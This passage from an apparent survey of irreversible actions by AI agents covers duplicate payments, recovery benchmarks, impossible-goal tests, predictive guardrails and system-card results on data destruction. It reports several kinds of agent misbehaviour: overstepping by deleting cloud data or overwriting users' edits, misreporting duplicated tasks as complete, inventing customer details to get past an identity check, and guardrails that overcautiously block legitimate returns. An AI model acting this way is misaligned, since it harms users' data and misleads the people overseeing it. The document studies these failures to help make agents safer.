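4. The original payment then takes effect, and the customer has paid twice.

The argument applies when the service doesn't accept keys and the delay has no known limit. If the limit is known, the agent can wait that long and then check. When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave exactly-once results in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave exactly-once results in only 84% of runs, and a run took 50 simulated minutes on average.

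All 123 agents that waited at least a minute on their own initiative before resending the request produced a duplicate. Most had waited for the delay listed in the service's documentation, which is the time a completed change takes to appear in a search. The documentation doesn't specify how long a request can stay in transit.

Being able to check whether an action went through can make agents more likely to duplicate it. Frontier models duplicated about 30% of unprotected actions that they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those they couldn't. They trusted an out-of-date result when they could check, but usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened, when they couldn't. When GPT-6 Sol was told that a safeguard would check before any repeat, it asked for help less often, and its duplication rate after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

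Keys avoid the problem because the late original and the retry share a label, and the server carries out only one of them. When Li let every action accept a key, agents used one in 98% of runs with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The retry must use the same key as the original, though. None of the 432 retries that did so after a delayed request led to a duplicate, but in two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry and the action happened twice.

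The rule for generating keys determines which requests count as the same. UndoBench derives the key from the task and the call's arguments, so two intended payments of the same amount to the same person would get the same key, and the server would drop the second. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also include a time interval in the key. This allows a later payment, but a retry that falls into the next interval gets a new key and is no longer protected against duplication. A safer design would create one key for each intended action and save it until the agent knows the outcome.

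### Starting from another agent's failed attempt

A lost acknowledgement is a single fault at a known point, but agents also have to recover from long series of their own mistakes, which can leave broken files in the environment and wrong conclusions in the context. Letta, a company that builds long-running agents, describes a test of this kind of recovery in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025).

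Letta had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and kept the runs that failed. Five stronger models then continued from where it had stopped. They averaged 11.2%, compared with 26.3% from a clean start. The ranking also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third in recovery. GPT-5 ranked first in recovery despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start.

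Part of the drop may come from the choice of tasks, since the ones GPT-4o mini failed are probably harder than average. If the 26.3% covers all of Terminal-Bench, the two averages aren't directly comparable. A better baseline would be the average on the same tasks after a reset.

Letta also varied what the new agent received, which helps to separate the damaged environment from the misleading context:

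| What the new agent gets | Performance |
|---|---|
| A clean environment | Best |
| The environment left by the failed run | Much worse |
| That environment and a summary of the earlier actions | Worse again |
| That environment and the full list of earlier actions | Worst |

The difference between the first two rows reflects both the damage and the choice of tasks. The last three rows start from the same environment, so the differences between them are due to the context. Including a list of what the first agent did hurt the repair on balance.

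An agent without the old record would avoid the misleading context, but it couldn't escape a dead end. Recovery-Bench doesn't establish which failed runs ended in one, so some of its tasks may be impossible for any model.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a more precise way to isolate the context. The harness leaves the environment unchanged and replaces only the agent's latest observation, either with an outdated one or with nothing. The agent then either carries on or tries to recover from the same state. It can recover by querying the environment again or by rethinking its plan with the information it already has, but only querying can bring back a fact that is missing from the context.

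The early steps of a failed run can still be useful. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) took failed runs by the model EvoCUA-32B on OSWorld and used a language model to find the step where each went wrong. Restarting just before that step worked better than starting over, especially when few attempts were allowed. Even going back to a random earlier step worked better than starting over. The experiment restored the earlier state perfectly, which an agent that has sent emails or payments can't count on.

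The Recovery-Bench scores are from August 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. In September 2026, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a corrected version of the original benchmark's successor, lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% from a clean start. GPT-6 Astra may also be much better than the models Recovery-Bench tested at recovering from another agent's mistakes.

### Recognising an impossible goal

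When recovery is impossible, the best an agent can do is stop and explain the problem. Several benchmarks test this with tasks that are impossible from the start. In one example from *MIRAGE-Bench*, the user asks the agent to sort a list of incidents by a column that doesn't exist, "Company eye". A GPT-4o agent selected the column "Company" instead.

The benchmark freezes a run at the point where the agent has enough information to see the problem, and a second model judges only the next step. That step gets full marks if it clearly reports the problem, half marks if the agent keeps searching or waits, and no marks if the agent acts as if the goal were possible. The last column of the table is the published rate for unachievable goals, and the other two columns are derived from that rate and the average score.

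| Model | Reports the problem | Keeps looking or waits | Acts as if the goal were possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 41% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 33% | 65% |

An agent that acts as if an impossible goal were possible may click on buttons that don't exist, or leave out the impossible part without telling the user. An impossible request can therefore lead to a real and unwanted change. In one case, the user wanted six laptops with a configuration the shop didn't offer, and the agent set the quantity to six and clicked "Order Now".

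An agent that scrolls down once more may report the problem one step later, so the first column probably understates how often these models would eventually have told the user about it. The judge's scores also matched human scores in only about 76% of sampled cases. All the models are from 2025 or earlier.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 400 unsolvable cases of four types. The models have to reject the task instead of writing a plan, and they don't execute any steps. The table shows the percentage of cases that each of six models rejected.

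| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 40 | 75 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65 | 43 | 65 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 65 | 75 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 19 | 16 | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76 | 31 | 29 | 84 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 61 | 10 | 2 | 44 |

All the models were fairly good at noticing contradictions, which are visible in the request itself. They were much less consistent at noticing when something was missing. Their usual mistake was to fill the gap with an assumption and keep planning.

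Newer models still miss many impossible tasks. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 of them by removing the tools that every successful run of the original task had used. Human reviewers agreed that about 94% of a sample were impossible. The models were instructed to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, but GPT-5.5 still went ahead in 23.5% of cases on average, and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. On tasks from τ-bench, GPT-5.5 went ahead in 35.5% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 99.1%.

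### Giving up too early

A model that rejected every task would get a perfect score on unsolvable cases, so a useful test must also include tasks that only look impossible. Sun and colleagues include 300 cases in which a tool fails but a substitute is available. The 12 models gave up in 0% to 2% of these cases. Persisting with the broken tool was more common. Gemini 2.5 Flash retried it in 24.3% of cases, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, switched to the substitute in 78.0%.

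In another 900 cases, the model had to continue a partly finished, solvable task, and it stopped too soon in 0.8% to 4.4% of them. These tests suggest that models go on too long far more often than they stop too soon, but each test covers only the next few steps. Agents have more chances to stop during a longer task, and those in ComplexMCP, the test with the leftover banana in the shopping cart, did sometimes give up early.

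Whether an agent should persist depends on why the tool failed. *Bench2Robust* (2026) tests two kinds of failure. In one setting, tools fail at random but the original route stays open, so trying again can work. In the other, one route is permanently blocked and the agent has to find another. A third setting with every route blocked would show whether the same agent also stops when it cannot succeed.

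### Dead ends the agent caused itself

Tasks that are impossible from the start are only a proxy for the dead ends described in earlier sections. An agent can see from its tool list that a tool is missing before it has done anything. To recognise a dead end it has created, it must work out what its action changed, often while its context still indicates that the action succeeded. For example, the Gemini CLI agent that overwrote a user's files acted throughout on the false assumption that it was moving them into a folder.

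Stopping is also less useful after an agent has done damage than when it rejects an impossible request before doing any. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file needs to tell the user which file it deleted and when, because the user may still be able to restore it before a recycle bin empties.

The nearest evidence in these studies comes from Li. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs ended with at least one duplicate, and in 90% of them the agent reported the task as completed. In 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Some of these agents had no way of knowing, since a request that the network delivers twice returns a normal confirmation. Others had seen a timeout and still didn't mention it. (A later section covers what agents report after real deletions.)

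*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replays recorded runs up to a chosen point and tries the reference solution from there, the same partial test that an earlier section suggested for AppWorld. An evaluator could use it to test directly whether an agent notices a dead end, by finding where the goal probably became unreachable and reading what the agent told the user after that point.

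## Can an agent avoid dead ends by looking ahead?

An agent that notices it has destroyed a file can tell the user, but it still can't finish the task. It would do better to work out the consequences before deleting the file. It can either try actions in the real environment and go back when they turn out badly, or predict their results and carry out only the action that looks best.

### Why trial and error fails

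Trial and error works well if a failed trial costs only time. Suppose the agent in the file move knows nothing about its tools and keeps picking one at random from those that change something. In S0, where only the old server has the file, it either copies the file or deletes the only version. In S1, where both servers have it, it either deletes the source, which completes the move, or deletes the copy and is back in S0. If p₀ and p₁ are its chances of success from these two states, then

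p₀ = ½ p₁ and p₁ = ½ + ½ p₀

so p₀ = 1/3. The agent destroys the file two times out of three. With resets, it could learn not to delete the source first. Without them, it learns this only by losing the file, which is too late for this task.

### Searching in the real environment

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent that explores several routes before choosing one. From each page, a language model proposes up to five actions, and the search program carries them out. A language model also scores the pages by whether the task looks finished, on track or failed. The search continues from the most promising page found so far, even if that means going back several steps.

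With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Both benchmarks host their own copies of websites such as shops and forums, so the program can return to an earlier page by resetting the site and replaying the actions that led there.

Nobody can reset a real shop this way. If two branches of the search each place an order, the customer gets two orders, even if the agent chooses a third branch. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping destructive actions out of the search in real use, for example with a classifier that recognises them.

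A later system, *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), builds such precautions into the search. Before an action, simple rules flag most button clicks and any press of Enter as possibly destructive. The search prefers safe actions at first and postpones the flagged ones. After an action, the program checks whether the action caused a type of web request that usually changes data on the server. If so, it gives up all earlier pages as places to return to and starts a new search from the current page. This stops the search from relying on a way back that may no longer exist, though it doesn't undo the action.

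WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's tasks with GPT-4o. Most of the improvement over the earlier 19.2% probably has little to do with search, because its basic agent was already much stronger. Dihan and colleagues added the parts one after another on a subset of 155 tasks:

| Version | Success, % |
|---|---|
| One action at a time | 47.7 |
| Several varied candidates, with invalid ones removed | 54.8 |
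| Adding ordinary tree search | 51.6 |
| Adding the handling of destructive actions and faster returns | 51.6 |
| Adding the rule that postpones risky actions | 58.7 |
| Adding a trial return in a second browser tab | 60.0 |

Ordinary tree search lost five tasks, and the complete system solved eight more than the best version without search. Differences of this size could be due to chance. The selection rule also depends on factors other than risk, such as how promising an action looks. Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance turned out to be destructive, so the rules postpone many harmless clicks.

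### Searching in a predicted environment

When an agent cannot go back, it can explore its options by predicting their results instead of trying them. WebDreamer, the system in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to describe what each candidate action would change on the page. It scores these descriptions, carries out only the action with the best score, and repeats the process on the resulting page. A model that predicts an environment in this way is called a world model.

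The table compares WebDreamer with tree search and with a reactive agent, which chooses each action without exploring. All three use GPT-4o.

| | Reactive | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, success in % | 17.6 | 26.2 | 23.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web, success in % | 26.0 | – | 37.0 |
| Mind2Web-Live, success in % | 20.2 | – | 25.0 |
| Seconds per VisualWebArena shopping task | 87.7 | 785.7 | 179.4 |

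Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live use real websites, so Gu and colleagues could not run tree search on them. On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer was slightly less successful than tree search but about four times as fast. The benchmark scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many irreversible mistakes WebDreamer's predictions prevented.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. At two or three steps, the model predicted useful actions that weren't available on the predicted page, so every route began to look good. But an agent that looks only one step ahead will miss many dead ends. When the τ-bench agent exchanged Yusuf Rossi's keyboard, the next state looked like progress, and the agent would have had to look further to see that it could no longer exchange the thermostat. Looking further also takes much more computation, because five candidates at each step make five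 routes one step ahead and 3,125 routes five steps ahead. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes the same trade-off between short-sighted prediction, which takes little computation, and deep search, which takes a lot.

Better predictions alone would not be enough to avoid dead ends. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models test actions in an exact copy of the environment before taking them. The tasks included Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and FrozenLake, where a wrong step drops the player through the ice. Averaged over four kinds of task, six models did worse with the copy than without it, one did equally well, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini improved, both slightly. On FrozenLake alone, GPT-5's score rose from 77% to 89%.

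GPT-5 used the copy in only about a fifth of its runs. Agents that used it frequently tended to repeat the same simulations without making progress. Forcing the models to simulate before each action made their results even worse. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, but the experiment shows that an agent can have perfect forecasts and still use them badly.

### Mistakes that cause no error

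Some of the worst mistakes look like successes when the agent makes them. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies these mistakes in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. For example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks it, and then uses the unwashed board for salad vegetables. Every action succeeds, but the salad is unsafe to eat.

The model writes a complete plan for each of 100 dishes, about 27 actions on average, and a program called the executor runs it line by line in two phases:

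1. During the run, the executor checks each action's preconditions. If the robot tries to pick up an egg while it is already holding a bowl, this counts as an immediate failure. The executor also updates hidden properties. Raw meat contaminates the board, and the board contaminates whatever touches it next.
2. After the last step, the executor looks for problems that the plan never resolved, such as contaminated food that the robot served uncooked or a stove it left on. These are latent failures.

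A latent failure counts as irreversible if no later action could restore a valid state. Forgetting the salt in a soup is reversible because the robot can add it later, but contaminating salad vegetables is irreversible. In planning terms, an irreversible failure is a dead end for the goal of a safe meal. Whether a failure is irreversible depends on what the simulated kitchen contains, since the robot could start the salad again if there were more vegetables in the fridge.

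Lu and colleagues tested six models with a plain prompt and with a "counterfactual foresight" prompt. In the second, they told the model to predict what each action would change, check for violations and hazards, and revise the action if it found any. The table shows the results without and with foresight. The first three columns give the number of plans out of 100.

| Model | No failure | Latent failure | Irreversible failure | Irreversible failures per plan |
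|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 → 54 | 56 → 17 | 24 → 14 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 → 24 | 32 → 24 | 20 → 21 | 0.24 → 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 → 52 | 29 → 20 | 28 → 16 | 1.03 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 → 0 | 52 → 43 | 45 → 43 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 → 26 | 48 → 35 | 36 → 30 | 1.46 → 1.14 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 → 1 | 46 → 37 | 34 → 37 | 1.46 → 1.31 |

With the plain prompt, no model wrote more than 17 error-free plans, and up to 56 of a model's plans had a latent failure. According to the abstract, foresight reduced latent failures by up to 72% and irreversible ones by up to 75%. Both figures are reductions in failures per plan for Claude Opus 4.6, whose latent failures fell from 1.06 to 0.30 per plan. The number of its plans with at least one irreversible failure fell by only 43%, from 28 to 16. That number matters more for the cook, since one contaminated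 salad is enough to ruin the meal. It rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 27B.

Further tests with GPT-5.4 suggest why foresight helped. The table gives failures per plan.

| Method | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Feedback from the executor after every step (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 |
| Examples of latent failures in the prompt | 1.06 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
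| Foresight, state tracking only | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Foresight, hazard checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Foresight, both parts | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Step-by-step feedback almost eliminated immediate failures but made latent ones more common. An agent gets no warning when it contaminates a board, and the extra actions it takes to correct other errors give it more chances to contaminate one.

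Tracking the state didn't reduce latent failures by itself, but checking for hazards halved them, so much of the benefit came from prompting the model to look for danger and less from simulating the kitchen. The paper's comparison also lists foresight as an addition to a prompt that already had examples, so the examples may account for part of the gain. SIMMER covers only kitchens, where people already know most of the hazards.

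### Do forecasts change what an agent does?

Some safeguards use predictions to stop dangerous actions. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The project works, but other programs that depended on the old version break, and the user may have to reinstall the system. For each action, SafePred uses a model to predict the next screen and the longer-term effects, and compares these predictions with written safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent gets an explanation and must propose a different action.

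Chen and colleagues report safe behaviour in over 97.6% of cases. But many of their tests involve an attacker's hidden instructions, so the result is weak evidence about dead ends that an agent creates by itself.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the general approach on newer models. In one setting, the agent could ask for a forecast. In another, a guard blocked actions with a bad forecast. The table compares agents without forecasts with agents that had the guard. The first two columns are scores out of 100 for office-style workflows, and the last is the percentage of simulated household tasks completed with confirmed safety.

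| Model | Rule-following, workflows | Task completion, workflows | Safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The guard improved rule-following in all four workflow comparisons, but in the household it helped only Gemini. Guarded agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens as unguarded ones in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household. Optional forecasts changed little, partly because agents often did not use them. GPT-5.6 Terra requested a forecast in a quarter of its workflow runs and never in the household.

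Zhao and colleagues tampered with the forecasts in Qwen3.5-27B's workflows to test whether their content mattered. Replacing the forecasts with irrelevant text raised the rule-following score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Inverting the forecasts produced the highest rule-following score, 90.1, but task completion was only 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a high rule-following score doesn't prove that the forecasts were good.

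They also replaced the forecasts with real results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Rule-following stayed about the same, at 84.7. Checking each action by itself doesn't ensure that later ones are safe. In separate tests of the forecasts, several models missed many more risks beyond the first step.

### Searching for a way back before acting

When an agent proposes a call that changes something, *POLAR* searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the change, and blocks the call if it finds none that is good enough. This avoids having to forecast the distant future.

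The search relies on a description of the tools that a person has written in advance. It specifies which tool can undo which, and gives each of these links a weight w between 0 and 1 for how confident the author is. Each undo step then gets a score:

| What the description specifies | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | w |
| The action is reversible if a certain condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
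| Another tool compensates for the action at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good or affects the outside world | 0 |

A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. The program refuses calls that score below 0.80. With a weight of 0.95, for example, a cancellation with a loss of 10% scores 0.855 and is allowed, while one with a loss of 20% scores 0.76 and is refused.

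In the file move, the description could specify that "delete source" is reversible if the new server has a copy. POLAR would then allow the deletion in S1 and refuse it in S0, so the agent could finish the move but not destroy the only copy. If the author forgot the condition and just listed "copy back" as the inverse, the program would approve the deletion in both states, because it relies on the description and doesn't simulate the state after the action or test whether the undo works.

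The test used τ²-bench, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and domain. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average reward, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron-9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
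| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

POLAR helped in eight of the 18 combinations, mainly with weaker models in the airline domain. The two strongest models lost reward in both airline and retail. In retail, the program most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders, because its description marks them as affecting the outside world. Customers often ask for these actions. GPT-OSS-120B's retail reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

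Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo changes. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, a version that recognised only exact inverses gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080. The airline description contains no exact inverses, so the restricted version blocked nearly every change. This can raise the score because when a request should be refused, an agent that changes nothing leaves the database correct. The experiment also didn't record whether the blocked calls would have done harm.

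### What does blocking cost?

A refusal can leave a task unfinished, but it may also lead the agent to a better action. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with two small models on the original τ-bench. In its most thorough design, the model plans, proposes an action, and checks it against the shop's or airline's rules. It can revise a rejected action, up to three attempts per turn. "Safe success" means the run reached the right final state without breaking a rule. The table compares a plain agent with this design, in percent of runs.

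| Model and domain | Success | Safe success | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 → 23.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 → 21.5 | 0.0 → 0.6 | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 → 25.3 | 0.7 → 4.7 | 2.2 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 → 5.5 | 2.6 → 2.9 | 2.0 times as many |

Overall success barely changed, so the "tax" was mostly extra computation, some of it for the planning step, which the plain agent doesn't have. The third proposal went through even if the checker rejected it, but this happened in only 28 runs. Counting them all as failures would lower success by at most 0.3 percentage points.

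The extra computation did little to improve safety. For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, Sah and colleagues report that the checker caught 94.1% of forbidden proposals, yet almost no run finished without a violation. The model usually got around the identity check by inventing customer details instead of asking for them. In one run of the plain agent, it made up the name John Doe and a postcode, and the simulated shop accepted them.

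These figures come from a single study of weak models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safeguards, cites two other benchmarks that show a similar gap between blocking bad actions and completing tasks safely, but neither reproduces these figures.

POLAR's losses in retail were much larger, probably because of what each program rejects. An agent that has skipped an identity check can ask for the missing details and try again, but no revision makes a product return reversible, so a customer who wants one can't get it. Asking the user to confirm, as SABER does, would allow the return but would require the frequent approval requests seen in Waghmare and Sufi's replay.

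### Learning to return, and paying for lost options

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from repeated trials and numerical rewards, worked on this problem before language model agents became common. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach et al., 2017) trains two policies together, one to do the task and one to return to the starting state. The second policy also learns to estimate how well a return would go from each situation. If the estimate for a proposed action is too low, the agent abandons the attempt and goes back while it still can.

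This replaces most of the resets a person would otherwise have to do. But the estimate is unreliable until the agent has some experience, so the agent may still get stuck during training and need help. POLAR uses a written description for the same purpose, which avoids the training but requires someone who knows the tools.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, instead make the agent pay for every state it puts out of reach. Let R(s; x) be 1 if the agent can get from state s to state x and 0 if it can't. Compared with a baseline state b, the undiscounted penalty for being in s is

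d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. The penalty is therefore the share of states that the agent could reach from the baseline but no longer can. For the file move with S0 as the baseline:

| State x | Reachable from S0 | Reachable from S2 | Reachable from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, old server only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S1, both servers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
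| S2, new server only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S3, neither server | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

From S2, the agent can copy the file back and reach every other state, so finishing the move carries no penalty. Destroying the file carries a penalty of 3/4 because three of the four states can no longer be reached. A discounted version also penalizes longer routes. If each step multiplies reachability by 0.9, the penalty is about 0.05 in S2 and 0.68 in S3.

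If the goal was reachable from the baseline, every dead end has a positive undiscounted penalty, since at least the goal is out of reach. But the penalty can be tiny, because all states count equally. In the earlier 30-file example, which has 10¹⁸ states, a dead end that cut off only the goal would have a penalty close to zero. With so many states, a program could only estimate the penalty.

Using the starting state as the baseline causes another problem when something other than the agent changes the environment. If a colleague deletes a file on purpose, the agent is penalized for the loss and has a reason to undo the deletion. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also consider baselines that represent what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

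### When the task requires an irreversible step

Suppose the "copy back" tool is no longer available. The agent can still complete the move, but the only other state it can reach from S2 is now S3. The penalty in S2 rises from 0 to 2/4, because S0 and S1 are out of reach. The penalty in S1 is still 0.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing the task, minus β times the penalty in the state where it stops. Finishing the move earns 1 − β/2, and stopping in S1 earns 0. If β is above 2, the agent earns the most by leaving both copies in place forever, which keeps every option open but fails the task.

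If the user wants the file erased from both servers, the goal is S3 and finishing is worth 1 − 3β/4, so the agent refuses for any β above 4/3. With β = 1.5, it would move the file but wouldn't erase it on request. Lowering β below 4/3 permits both, but it also reduces the penalty for accidental losses. The penalty is the same whether the user asked for the loss or the agent caused it by mistake, much as POLAR refuses a return whether or not the customer wants one.

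One possible remedy is to compare the agent's state with the state after a properly finished task, instead of the starting state. In the move without "copy back", the baseline would then be S2. Finishing would carry no penalty, and destroying the file would carry a penalty of 1/4, because the agent could no longer reach S2. If the user had asked the agent to erase the file, the baseline would be S3 and the deletion would carry no penalty. To use this baseline, the agent has to know which losses the request includes, and if that is unclear, it has to ask the user before it deletes anything.

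## How often do current models destroy data they should have kept?

AI companies test for this before they release a model and publish the results in documents called system cards. The results vary widely. In an OpenAI test from July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote data it should have kept in about one in six cases. In a test of workplace apps that OpenAI published in September, the same model took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, took none. Both tests deliberately create situations where mistakes are likely, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

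### When the user edits the same files

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. For example, if a user changes a line in a file that an agent is working on, and the agent restores the version it expected, the user's change is lost.

Harmless-sounding requests can also lead an agent to destroy data. If the user asks it to "reset the branch", it may run `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes to tracked files. Git's history has no copy of those changes, so they can't be restored from it. A request to "clean the folder" can lead the agent to run `git clean -xfd`, which deletes files that Git doesn't track.

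OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It trained GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex the same way. It also built a test of how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The next table combines scores from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A perfect score is 1.

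| Model | Score in the earlier cards | Score in the GPT-5.6 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.73 |

The scores rose for most of this period, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model trained with the simulated user, gained 0.05 over its predecessor, but the release before it had already gained 0.04. The cards don't give the number of test cases, so differences this small could be due to chance.

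The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions that the company had also added instructions to its command-line agent for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI later confirmed that it had tested earlier models with additional cautious prompts. Part of the jump may therefore come from the prompt.

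### Did GPT-5.6 get worse?

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on the extra prompts urging caution and instead trained the models to avoid overwriting data. It also wanted the models to work more independently. Sol, the largest of the three models, scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. If the scores are shares of test runs without overwriting, overwriting rose from 12% to 17% of runs, an increase of about 40%.

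The card doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 still had the cautious prompt in this comparison. If it did, some of the difference may come from removing the prompt. GPT-5.5's score had also fallen from 0.90 to 0.88. OpenAI notes that the comparison values come from recent versions of the older models.

A model can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing, so the GPT-5.6 card adds a second score for runs in which the model both protected the data and completed the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 0.44 on this second score.

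| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Protected the data and completed the task | 44% | 44% |
| Protected the data but got the task wrong | 44% | 39% |
| Overwrote data it should have kept | 12% | 17% |

The last two rows are derived from the published scores, again assuming these are shares of the same runs. Someone who looked only at successful runs would rate the two models equally. They differ in their failures, like the two agents in the section on scoring, only one of which left its failed tasks solvable.

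### Undoing only its own work

Deleting the right things is harder when the user asks for a deletion. If an agent has worked in a project for hours and the user wants the agent's changes removed, it has to separate them from the changes the user made in the meantime. This is the selective undo described in the section on labels, except that here the agent has to work out which changes were its own.

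OpenAI trained its agents to do this and tested them on long, difficult runs with simulated user work:

| Model | Perfect reversion | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did worst on both measures, although it scored 0.88 on the main test. A model that leaves a user's edits alone while writing code may still delete them during clean-up. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 mainly in perfect reversion. The score for preserving the user's work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57, so even the best model in this comparison often failed to protect it.

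### The wrong virtual machines

The overwriting test covers data that is in the agent's way. OpenAI also looks for broader overreach by replaying its employees' coding sessions. It keeps the conversation up to a certain point, lets the new model write the next turn, and uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. A monitoring model then grades the new turn from 0 to 4 for misaligned behaviour. Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

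GPT-5.6 Sol took grade 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. The company attributes this kind of behaviour to overeagerness and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats as allowed anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden. It suspects that the increase came partly from greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. In the card, OpenAI advises users to supervise the model's coding work, especially in long sessions.

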